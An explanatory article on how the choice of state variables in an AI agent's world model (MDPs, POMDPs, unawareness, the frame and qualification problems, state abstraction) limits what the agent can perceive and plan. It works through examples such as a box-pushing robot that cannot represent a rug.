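# How the choice of variables in an AI agent's world model limits what it can perceive and reason about

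## How designers describe a world to an agent as a list of variables

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. To plan, it needs a description of the world. Designers often supply one as a fixed list of named features, such as where a robot is, whether a door is open and how much charge the battery holds. These features, called state variables, and an account of how actions change them make up the agent's world model. The agent's predictions, plans and objectives can involve only the variables on the list, even when a missing feature matters in the real world.

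A description can have very little detail and still be good enough. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a thermostat that is either off or heating, in a room that is cold, comfortable or hot. These six combinations leave out nearly everything about the house, but they are all a thermostat needs.

The usual mathematical form for such descriptions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

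- a set of states, which are the different ways the world can be
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for every state and action

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward usually counts for a little less the later it comes.

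*Decision Processes*, another section of the same textbook, models Sam's choice each weekend between partying and resting. The model's only variable is whether Sam is healthy or sick. A healthy Sam stays healthy with probability 0.7 after a party and 0.95 after a rest. A sick Sam recovers with probability 0.1 after a party and 0.5 after a rest. Partying earns a reward of 10 if Sam is healthy and 2 if sick, while resting earns 7 if healthy and 0 if sick. If each week's reward counts for 0.8 as much as the previous week's, the best policy is to party when healthy and rest when sick. If a healthy Sam has an exam on Monday, the policy is still to party, because the model has no variable for exams.

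MDPs assume the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything about the past that would help predict the next state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, note that this is a property of the model, not of the system being modeled. Whether a model of the same office satisfies it can depend on which variables the designer chooses.

### From states to variables

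Sam's model has two states, so its designer can list them. Most problems have far too many states to list, so designers use a factored representation. They name some variables and give each a set of possible values, and each state assigns one value to every variable. *Agent Design Space* calculates that thirty yes-or-no variables can distinguish 1,073,741,824 states. Thirty variables are much easier to specify and check than a billion individual states.

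There is a further saving, because in most systems each variable depends directly on only a few others. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, illustrate this with an administrator who looks after four computers in a ring. Each computer has one variable, working or failed. Whether it works at the next step depends on its own present status, on that of the computer before it in the ring, and on the administrator's action. If she leaves it alone, the probability that it will be working is

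- 0.95 if both computers work now
- 0.475 if it works and its neighbour has failed
- 0.0475 if it has failed and its neighbour works
- 0.0238 if both have failed.

A reboot restores it with certainty. The probability of a whole next state is the product of the probabilities for the single variables:

$$P(x' \mid x) = \prod_i P(x'_i \mid u_i)$$

Here $x'_i$ is the next value of variable $i$, and $u_i$ stands for the current values of its parents, the few variables that influence it.

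Four computers have sixteen states, so a full transition table for a single action has 256 entries, while the factored version needs four numbers per computer. The gap grows quickly with size. Guestrin and colleagues report experiments on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states, and 133 yes-or-no variables are enough to describe $10^{40}$ states. Even so, the time needed to find an exact solution can still grow exponentially with the length of the description, and their algorithms are approximate.

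Many robot planners use predicates, which are properties or relations that can hold of any object, such as one thing being on top of another. Predicates let a single rule about switches apply to every switch in a building, but the designer still fixes the set of predicates in advance. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) studies a robot whose model has a given set of predicates but whose real environment may contain further objects, predicates and effects.

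### What the designer decides

Boutilier and colleagues call the choice of features an important part of the design of a problem. Their example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its six features are its location, the tidiness of the lab, whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has the mail, whether the user wants coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. That comes to 400 states. In a model of this kind the designer makes several separate decisions, and can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right:

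- Which variables to include. The office robot has one for an outstanding coffee request and none for people standing in the hallway.
- How finely to divide their values. The robot's location has five values, one for each room and one for the hallway, so both ends of the hallway are the same place. Tidiness runs from 0 to 4, and the model has no way to distinguish two kinds of mess with the same score.
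- Which variables influence which. For a similar robot in *Decision Processes*, whether it will have coffee depends on whether it has coffee now, where it is and what it does. Someone might also hand it a cup in an unexpected place, and the designer has to decide whether to give that a probability above zero.
- Which variables the sensors report, and how reliably. The office robot can detect mail only in the mailroom, and even there its sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time.
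- Which variables the reward depends on. The computer administrator earns money for each working machine, and nothing else about the network affects her pay.

The last decision is easy to overlook because the model can include a variable, and the sensors can report it perfectly, even if it has no effect on the reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall. If the robot doesn't know that scratches are undesirable, it may not try to avoid making another.

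### The robot, the box and the rug

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) uses a common example of a missing variable from research on side effects. An agent has to push a box to a goal location as quickly as possible. Its model is accurate in everything the task requires, but the designer has overlooked what happens when a box goes over a rug, so the agent may dirty the rug on its way. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) use the same example and remark that designers typically make sure a model includes the details relevant to the assigned task. A designer who does this can still overlook the rug, because it has nothing to do with getting the box to the goal.

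Suppose this robot is in a living room whose floor is divided into 25 squares. The model has two variables, the robot's square and the box's square. Since the two cannot share a square, there are 600 states. The robot can move in four directions, pushes the box by moving into it, and receives more reward the sooner the box arrives. No variable describes the floor covering. The owners sometimes move the rug, so the two positions do not determine whether the box is on the rug or on bare boards, and the robot has the same description for both situations.

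If the rug covers a single square, the designer could add a variable for its position, which would raise the total from 600 states to 15,000. The designer could instead add a yes-or-no variable for whether each square is covered. This would allow for any number of rugs of any shape, but it would raise the total to more than 20 billion. In either case, the extra information could change the robot's route only if the model also had a variable for whether the rug is clean, or some penalty for pushing the box across it.

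### Poorly sensed, discarded or absent

The robot might dirty the rug for quite different reasons, and people easily confuse them.

Suppose the designer did include the rug's position and a penalty for dirtying it, but the camera cannot reliably distinguish a dark rug from dark boards. The model then contains a variable that the sensors do not fully reveal, which is called partial observability. The standard tool for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation, depending on the action and the state it leads to. Since the agent cannot observe the state directly, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state in the model, and updates it after each action and observation. Its policy then gives an action for each belief state.

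Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the revision with a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If a wall blocks the movement, the agent stays where it is. At first the agent gives each of the three plain squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. It would probably have reached the goal from the second square, so it is now much less likely to have started there, and the probabilities for its current position are 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although it has seen only identical squares.

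The same calculation works for the rug. Say the robot gives a probability of 0.2 to the rug being on the square ahead, and its camera has the error rates of the office robot's mail sensor, so that it reports a rug with probability 0.92 when there is one and 0.05 when there is none. After a report of a rug, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.92}{0.2 \times 0.92 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.82$$

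The robot might now take a detour or take a second picture. A POMDP treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way, so the robot can weigh the benefit of looking at the floor again against the time it takes.

This uncertainty is only about the values of variables already in the model. Kaelbling and colleagues define the planning problem as finding the best behaviour given a complete and correct model of the world's dynamics. A belief state can assign a probability to every square where the rug might be, but it cannot represent the possibility that the designer forgot a variable.

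Even if the robot has an excellent camera, its planner can't take the rug into account if software first reduces each picture to two numbers, the robot's square and the box's square. Designers often discard information like this on purpose. Boutilier and colleagues describe analysts who build a model by hand and ignore the features they consider irrelevant. A better camera wouldn't help, because what an agent can observe of its side effects depends on its state representation as well as its sensory input, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey. If the robot stores its pictures, an engineer can still go back to them and find the rug.

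Finally, the robot may have neither a variable for floor coverings nor a sensor that responds to them. This is the plainest case of unawareness, which means that an agent's model lacks a variable. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) defines it by comparing the true set of variables, actions and reward-relevant variables with the part of that set that the agent has at a given time. The paper assumes that an agent cannot observe a variable it is unaware of, so the agent receives the true state with the missing variables removed. In the paper's medical example, an agent prescribes a drug that harms carriers of a newly discovered genetic trait, and it cannot detect the trait in a patient while it is unaware that the trait exists.

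In one of their test problems, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The true problem has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, but the robot starts with one variable, whether its owner has coffee, and one action, moving. It therefore distinguishes two states where the world has 64. Because it has no variable for rain, it can't assign rain even a low probability, such as 0.01, and then raise it after a wet afternoon.

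A missing variable also distorts the agent's model of its own actions. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) considers a robot whose model lacks temperature, which the human's model includes. Applying coolant cools a hot object in the human's model but has no such effect in the robot's, which cannot represent an object as hot. Because the missing variable drops out of both the conditions for actions and their results, its absence in that setting can only make a goal look easier to reach. Similarly, the straight line across the room looks like the best route to the box-pushing robot because its model contains nothing that could count against it.

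By the definition of unawareness, the planner is unaware of the rug whether the robot's software discards the data about it or the robot's model and sensors had no way to register it. The difference doesn't affect planning, but it matters for repair, because in the first case the data exist and in the second someone has to supply a new sensor or tell the robot what it is missing.

Innes and Lascarides decide against treating unawareness as an extreme form of partial observability, in which the model has an unlimited supply of unnamed hidden states and the agent works out how many it needs. One reason is that the existing version of this method could not handle the discovery of a new action. Another is that hidden states are not tied to explicit concepts, so an agent could hardly justify a decision to its user or ask an expert a sensible question about what it lacks. This second objection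 matters most when people are available to answer. A robot that has to cope alone might do well enough with a hidden state that happens to track the rug, even if nobody, including the designer, could say what the state represented.

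## Why no list of variables covers everything that matters

The designer of the box-pushing robot could repair its model as soon as somebody mentioned the rug. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ran into a harder problem when he tried to express common knowledge as sentences of logic, so that a program could deduce what to do. Whatever conditions he listed for an action to succeed, he could think of another. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions like these makes the rule for using a boat almost impossible to apply, and the list is still incomplete. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In a factored model, every extra condition also needs a variable, and the robot needs some way to find out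 that variable's value before it acts.

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle avoids this problem by convention. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The usual model has three variables: the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The travellers get from 331 to 000 in eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines someone who first suggests walking to a bridge upstream, and then suggests a helicopter. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording rules out none of this. Most people understand that nothing is relevant to a puzzle beyond its stated details and what common knowledge adds to them. Someone planning a real river crossing would have less reason to assume this.

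### What an action changes

Designers have a similar difficulty with the results of actions. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a logical description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. While formalizing a telephone call, they found that to prove a person who looks up a number and dials it will get through, they had to add a premise that the person still has the telephone after looking in the phone book. If a designer writes a separate statement for each variable an action leaves unchanged, the number of statements can approach the number of actions times the number of variables, which is 24 for the coffee-buying robot with four actions and six variables.

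A general rule can replace most of these statements: a condition holds after an action if the action causes it, or if it held before and the action does not end it. The rule works only if the designer has listed all the effects. Suppose the box-pushing robot does have a variable for whether the rug is clean, but the designer forgot to specify that pushing a box over the rug can dirty it. The robot will then predict that the rug stays clean whatever it does.

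Many effects are hard to list because they are indirect. Closing a switch also turns on a lamp, and the light may wake someone sleeping in the room. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) defines the ramification problem as that of handling effects that an action's description omits but that follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on each other. With such laws, a designer can describe the wiring once instead of mentioning the lamp in the description of every action that might affect it.

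Suppose a law says that a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both closed. If the second switch is already closed and somebody closes the first, the law is satisfied if the lamp comes on, but also if the second switch springs open and the lamp stays off. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* therefore argues that background knowledge should take the form of causal laws, so that a change can occur only if something causes it. Progress has also come from other formalisms, such as the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects. With only minor additions, it can handle even indirect effects that interact instantly, according to *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus*.

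General laws help with qualifications too. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith propose that a program first work out the result of an action, ignoring possible obstructions, and then check whether that result breaks a domain law. If it does, the action is impossible. With a law that two objects cannot occupy the same square, the box-pushing robot would not need separate rules for sofas, chairs and walls.

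These methods greatly reduce what a designer has to write. But a law can relate only the variables in the model, and none of these methods would have added the rug to it.

### Treating the record as complete

Programs often fill the remaining gaps with the closed-world assumption, under which anything not recorded as true counts as false. People make the same assumption when they read a railway timetable. If it lists no train at three in the morning, they conclude that there isn't one, which is sensible because the railway has committed to listing every train.

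The assumption covers only statements that the program's vocabulary can express. If a robot's model has a predicate for rugs but no record of a rug, the robot concludes that there is no rug, and a single new record can correct that conclusion. The original box-pushing robot has no such predicate, so although it behaves as if there were no rug, it has drawn no conclusion to correct.

McCarthy's answer to the qualification problem, circumscription, is a more general way of assuming that the known cases are the only ones. Take some facts $A$ that mention a property $P$. For any description $\Phi$ that can be written in the program's language, circumscription adds

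$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

If $\Phi$ meets every requirement the facts place on $P$, and everything fitting $\Phi$ has the property $P$, then nothing else has $P$. For example, if the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, the description "is A, B or C" meets both conditions, so the program concludes that there are no other blocks. Adding the fact that D is a block makes the description fail the first condition, so the conclusion no longer follows. This kind of reasoning is called non-monotonic because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

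McCarthy applies this to a program that moves blocks. Its rule is that a move succeeds unless something prevents it, and it lists three kinds of obstacle: one of the objects may not be a block, something may be on top of one of them, or the block may be too heavy. If the program finds none of these, it conjectures that nothing prevents the move. A program can conjecture in the same way that a boat is usable, but McCarthy points out that its language must then include "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that can exist. This makes the program somewhat more flexible, because a leak that nobody had considered can be added as another case without changing the rule about boats.

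Circumscription still doesn't identify what the program has failed to consider. McCarthy writes that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and he treats the method as a rule of conjecture in real life, although it can serve as a rule of inference in puzzles. The results also depend on the choice of predicates, such as whether a designer describes the same blocks by which one is on which, by which is above which, or by their heights and horizontal positions.

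A later version, in McCarthy (1984), *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. This is a form of default reasoning, in which a program assumes things are normal unless it has information to the contrary. It suits the frame problem because a program can treat every change as an exception and assume as few exceptions as possible. However, the simplest form can go wrong even when the model has every variable it needs. Suppose someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a person. In the expected story, the only exception to things staying as they are is that the victim dies. If the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, the victim survives, and that story also has only one exception, so the program has no basis for choosing the expected one. Researchers call this the Yale shooting problem and have developed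 several ways around it.

McCarthy argues that giving unlikely obstacles a low probability isn't enough, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they haven't yet set up the possibilities among which they would divide the probability. An agent that is unaware of a variable has the same difficulty. A designer can partly avoid it by giving rowing a 95% chance of success and letting the other 5% cover every cause of failure, named or not. The 95% figure may be accurate on average, but a robot whose model omits oars would still use it when the boat has none.

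### Rules, words and small worlds

Terry Winograd made a broader criticism after years of building such programs. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, which obeyed English commands about a simplified world of blocks. In a 1991 essay reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), he discussed expert systems, programs that store specialist knowledge as facts and if-then rules. One of his examples is a rule that a spill is sulfuric acid if a test for sulfate ions is positive. He described three weaknesses, which he called gaps of anticipation, blindness of representation and restriction of the domain.

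**Gaps of anticipation.** The designer of a system for handling acid spills may not consider that rain could leak into the building, that the power could fail or that a bottle could have the wrong label. A human expert can fall back on general knowledge when such things happen. Winograd also describes a power plant that fails because nobody wrote a rule for a particular fault occurring while the emergency system is being tested and the backup is out of order. The plant's model could contain a variable for each of these conditions and still lack a rule for the combination, so adding variables would not be enough.

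Winograd gives CADUCEUS as an example of an attempt to close the gaps. This medical diagnosis program had 500 disease profiles, several thousand symptoms and 6,500 rules about how symptoms relate. After fifteen years of development it was still not on sale, and according to one report it was 75% accurate on carefully selected cases. Its medical expert thought that adding another 50 diseases would make it workable. The 75% figure is weak evidence for Winograd's point, because it doesn't show how many errors came from missing diseases and how many from poor rules.

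**Blindness of representation** occurs when a variable is present but its meaning changes with context. A doctor who asks a nurse "Is the patient eating?" may want to know whether this is a good time for an examination. If the patient has anorexia, the doctor may be asking whether she has eaten a minimum amount in the past day, and after surgery, whether she has taken any nutrition by mouth. A nurse usually understands which is meant. A program with a single variable for eating gives unpredictable results unless everyone who writes a rule means the same thing by it. Designers can split the variable or add rules for interpreting it in each context, but Winograd points out that the new terms need interpretation too.

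This regress would matter most to someone who wanted a vocabulary that worked in every context. A hospital deciding when to remove a feeding tube could define "eating" precisely enough for that decision, but it would then have to keep the variable out of decisions it was not designed for.

Designers can avoid many of these problems by choosing a narrow task that needs little general knowledge. Winograd quotes Holt's remark that a brilliant chess move is not a sign of intelligence when the house is burning down. A program that represents only the board can find the right move, but that doesn't help anyone in the room. Winograd worries particularly about programs that evaluate doctors. Such a program scores some aspects of care and omits others, and doctors whose pay or promotion depends on it may gradually change how they practise.

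Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1988) argue that researchers could not combine small artificial worlds, such as SHRDLU's blocks, into something closer to ordinary life, as some had hoped. They distinguish a universe, which can be a set of related facts, from a world in the sense of "the business world", which also involves purposes, skills and practices. People make sense of business or theatre against a background of common human concerns. Small artificial worlds leave that background out, so combining them doesn't restore it.

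Dreyfus and Dreyfus also draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who came to reject his own early view that facts break down into basic objects. He asked what the simple parts of a chair are and concluded that the question has no absolute answer. A removal company might count the detachable pieces, and a chemist might count the materials. If the elements of a description always depend on its purpose, designers have no neutral list of variables to complete.

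Their strongest claim is that common sense may not consist of facts at all. A child who has played with water and sand for years may have learned to recognize typical cases and respond to them, without having any theory of liquids. They support this claim with the history of the field. Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher at MIT, had hoped to catalogue a few hundred thousand facts, but by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. That history shows that the task was much harder than its supporters expected, but not that it was impossible. Describing skills as facts might also be useful to a robot even if children learn in another way.

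### Programs that are correct relative to a model

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. Smith (1985) uses the case in *The Limits of Correctness* to ask whether a mathematical proof that the program was correct would have prevented the alarm.

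Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, answers that it would not. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. People write both in terms of the same model of the world. If that model has no moon, the program can match the specification perfectly and the alarm will still go off. Smith therefore prefers to call the result a proof of relative consistency.

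He shows how easily a specification can miss its purpose, even in arithmetic. Suppose it requires a program to factor a number $C$ into $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14 when the user wanted 2 and 7. If the designer excludes 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

A list of variables leaves out even more when it describes a physical object. Smith imagines a contract that specifies a refrigerator's temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. The buyer also expects that the refrigerator won't weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles when someone opens the door, but the contract mentions neither condition. It also omits that the temperature limits don't apply when a customer unplugs the refrigerator or runs a toaster inside it. A human reader supplies these conditions from common sense.

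Smith adds that models are useful because they leave things out, so they would be incomplete even if designers could think of everything. A model for prescribing a drug may include the patient's weight and ignore the patient's taste in music, and a model that tried to include everything would be too complex to use. But an action also affects things the model leaves out. A drug enters the patient's whole body, including everything about it that the model ignores. Some traffic lights detect the metal in vehicles, and bicycles often don't contain enough iron to trigger them, so a cyclist may wait at a red light because somebody left bicycles out of a model of traffic.

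Simulation has the same limit as proof if it uses the same model, because a simulated sky without a moon cannot reveal the fault. Nancy Leveson later made an argument similar to Smith's about software safety. In a passage quoted by egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, she attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, though she gives no figures there. A program can follow its requirements exactly and still cause harm.

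### Adding more knowledge

McCarthy was not persuaded that formal methods had reached their limit. His *Winograd's vagueness* (1986) responds to a book by Winograd and Fernando Flores that criticized the same tradition. He complains that the book barely presents the attack he would like to answer, but he accepts that some of its examples cause trouble for the formal methods then in use. He says handling these examples would require a considerable extension of non-monotonic reasoning, and perhaps also formalized contexts, which he had begun to study.

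One of Winograd's examples is the question "Is there water in the refrigerator?" Someone who is thirsty and someone looking for a leak want different answers. A formal context could record which kind of question this is, just as a medical program could record whether "eating" refers to the present moment or the past day. Winograd's objection would then apply to the contexts, since somebody has to decide which ones exist and how to recognize them. McCarthy's note is only a few paragraphs long and describes work to be done, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

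Douglas Lenat took the most direct approach and set out to write the missing knowledge down. Winograd reports that Lenat's team planned to encode about 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, leading to some 10,000 paragraphs, and then hire many people to enter "the last 99 percent". Lenat believed that researchers had long understood enough about representation and inference to do this. Winograd replied that an encyclopedia is the product of a particular culture, whose assumptions affect which facts it includes and the terms used to describe them. This is a good reason not to treat such a collection as neutral or complete, but a program could still benefit from knowing that rain comes through holes in roofs, regardless of who recorded that fact.

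### How far the argument goes

The rowboat argument generalizes from examples, and it doesn't apply everywhere. A chess program can have a complete description of its game because the rules determine which facts matter. The positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves are enough. That list becomes incomplete if the program must also decide what to do in situations outside the game, such as a house fire.

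The argument is convincing for real tasks, but it shows only that a designer will leave something out. Most of what designers leave out, such as a variable for sea monsters, makes no difference to the task. Smith himself says that every model fails to match the world in indefinitely many ways, and that the warning system's model failed in a way that was crucial to its purpose. He also thinks that some areas, such as warehouse inventories and aircraft approaching an airport, are regular enough for fairly good models. Winograd allows that expert systems work best in stable and precise technical fields, and that a system that developed through experience need not have the same blindness.

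The argument also does not show that any particular omission must be permanent. Once engineers knew the moon mattered, they could take it into account, but they could not rule out similar surprises.

Smith stresses that people have the same limitation, since human reasoning also relies on partial models. The officers in 1960 did not have a complete list of things that reflect radar, but they had other information that made an attack seem unlikely, and enough time to discuss it. Smith thinks that acting in the world can show people or machines where their models are wrong, as when a factory robot tries to grip a wheel and its force sensors show that the wheel is not where it predicted. To learn from this, the robot needs suitable sensors, some way to evaluate their readings, and the ability to revise its model. A factory can usually recover from a dropped wheel, but a mistake by a missile-warning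 system may leave no opportunity to correct the model.

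## What happens when the model treats different situations as the same

The box-pushing robot's model uses the same description whether the box has bare boards or a rug in front of it. Real situations that share a description are called merged states. The robot can still do well if one action suits both situations, but it cannot act differently on boards than on a rug.

In symbols, let $\phi(s)$ be the model's description of the real state $s$. The policy $\pi$ receives only the description, so the robot's action in state $s$ is $\pi(\phi(s))$. For two merged states,

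$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\phi(s_1)) = \pi(\phi(s_2))$$

A policy that chooses actions at random has the same limit, because it gives each action the same probability in both states. A faster computer or a better planning method does not remove this limit.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a driving agent trained in a simulator that contains no ambulances or fire trucks. On a real road, the agent represents its situation as the same state whether or not an ambulance is near, so it drives on when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator would not help. The researchers call such a state a blind spot because the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations the state represents.

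Merging also affects what an agent expects to happen. To plan, it needs one reward for each action in a merged state, although the real rewards may differ. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define that reward as a weighted average:

$$R_A(x, a) = \sum_{s:\,\phi(s) = x} \omega(s)\, R(s, a)$$

Here $x$ is the description, $a$ is the action, and the weights $\omega(s)$ of the real states behind $x$ add up to 1. The model averages the probabilities of what happens next in the same way. The definition puts no other condition on the weights, so they need not match how often each real state occurs.

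### What the missing variable costs

To see how much this can matter, suppose pushing the box straight ahead earns 10 on a bare floor and −100 on a rug, a detour earns 6 in both cases, and a rug is in the way on 10% of runs.

A robot that sees the floor pushes on bare boards and goes around the rug. On average it earns

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$$

A robot without the variable has to do the same thing on every run. If its training had the true mix of floors, its weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and it learns that pushing earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$ on average. So it always takes the detour and earns 6, the most any robot without the variable can earn. The rug stays clean, but the detour is unnecessary on nine runs out of ten.

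Now suppose the robot trained only on bare floors. The map from real situations to descriptions is unchanged, but the rug now has a weight of zero. The robot therefore always pushes, and on the rug it expects 10 but gets −1. It plans correctly given its model, but it would have done better there if it had known less about pushing and kept taking the detour.

A robot that has learned accurate averages can still dirty the rug. If a rug is in the way on a fraction $p$ of runs, pushing earns $10 - 110p$ on average, which is more than 6 whenever $p$ is below about 3.6%. With a rug on 3% of runs, always pushing earns an average of 6.7 and is the best policy available to the robot, even though it dirties the rug every time there is one. More training data would only make the robot more certain that it should push. Raising the penalty from −100 to −1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.4%, but the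 robot would still dirty a rug that appeared less often than that. A robot that could see the floor would avoid the rug however rare it was.

### A poor sensor is better than no variable

Suppose the designer adds a variable for the floor covering, along with a camera that identifies it correctly 80% of the time on either kind of floor. The robot's problem is now partial observability instead of a missing variable.

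The camera reports bare boards on 74% of runs. After such a report, the probability of a rug falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 2.7\%$$

Pushing is then worth about 7.03, so the robot pushes. On the other 26% of runs the camera reports a rug, the probability rises to about 31%, and the robot takes the detour. Its average is

$$0.74 \times 7.03 + 0.26 \times 6 \approx 6.76$$

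That is only 0.76 more than the robot without the variable earns, and the robot with the variable still dirties the rug on 2% of runs. A camera that was right less than about 75% of the time would be useless for this decision, because the probability of a rug would stay above 3.6% even after a report of bare boards.

The bigger difference is that the robot can act to reduce its uncertainty. If it can take a second picture whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, and it pushes only when both show bare boards, its average rises to 7.88. It can calculate in advance that the second picture is worth taking if doing so lowers that average by less than 1.12. A robot with no variable for the floor would calculate that the second picture is worth nothing, because neither result could change any prediction in its model.

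Any variable that tends to change with the floor covering separates the two situations to some extent, even if it isn't called "rug" and nobody chose it for that purpose. For example, a designer could skip the probabilities and add the camera's report to the robot's description of its situation. A robot trained on the true mix would then learn to push after one report and detour after the other, and it would also earn 6.76.

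### When merging costs nothing

A robot that ignores the colour of the box loses nothing if red and blue boxes behave alike and the owners want them in the same place. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the conditions under which designers had proposed merging states into five kinds. The same researchers summarize the results in Walsh, Li and Littman, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. A mapping from detailed states to coarser ones is a state abstraction, and the value of an action means the total reward an agent can expect after taking it. From the strictest to the loosest, the five kinds merge two states only if

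- every action has the same reward in both and the same probability of leading to each state of the smaller model
- every action has the same value in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards
- every action has the same value in both, if the agent acts optimally afterwards
- both have the same best action, with the same value
- both have the same best action.

With any of the first four, an agent can solve the smaller problem and get a policy that is also optimal in the detailed one. With the fifth, the resulting policy may not be optimal, because the merged states can be worth different amounts even though they share a best action.

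Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two doors. Pushing the box behind the far door earns a reward of 10, and pushing the box behind the near door earns 2. Pushing is the best action in both rooms, so the fifth condition allows a designer to merge them. The model then has one room with one average reward, so the robot takes the near door because it is closer, pushes the box, and earns 2 instead of 10.

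Walsh and colleagues compare three of the conditions in a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. The third condition on the list removes only the counter and keeps the colour, because the value of changing the colour depends on the current one. The fourth also removes the colour, because changing it is never the best action. The fifth keeps only the horizontal coordinate, which gives the smallest model, but standard planning methods then produce a policy that is not optimal in the full grid.

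The rug fails all five tests because the best action on a rug differs from the best action on boards. The result depends on the payoffs as much as on the floor. If the detour earned 11 instead of 6, it would be the best action on both floors and have the same value on both. The designer could then leave the floor covering out of the model without losing anything, no matter how often there was a rug.

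Treating different situations as the same can be harmless until the task changes. A robot that ignores the colour of boxes will fail once its owners want the red ones somewhere else. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the relevant variables in a set of sample tasks and keeps any that matter in at least one of them. They acknowledge that these variables may not be enough if there are few samples or the new task is rare.

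### Merging situations that are almost alike

Two real situations are seldom identical in every respect that matters, so the exact conditions often leave little to merge. Abel and colleagues therefore ask how much an agent can lose if merged states are only similar. In their main case, a designer may merge two states if, for every action, the optimal values in the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. From any real state $s$, the loss is then at most

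$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward of the best policy in the detailed problem, and $V^{\phi}(s)$ is the expected total reward of the policy the agent gets by solving the smaller problem.

The proof has three steps. First, the values in the smaller model differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Second, the agent may overrate one action and underrate another by this much, so its choice at any one step can lose at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. Third, the agent can make a similar mistake at every later step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

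If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10. Merging states whose values differ by at most 0.01 can reduce the total reward by at most 2. At a difference of 0.05, the bound reaches 10 and is useless, because no policy could lose more than that. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound becomes useless at a difference of only 0.005, so agents that plan far ahead need merged states to match much more closely.

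Abel and colleagues also bound the loss from merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which a designer can compare without first solving the whole problem. The bound gets weaker as the number of detailed states grows. With 600 states and $\gamma$ at 0.9, it is informative only if the differences in rewards and transition probabilities are below about 0.00001. These bounds describe worst cases, and actual losses can be far smaller.

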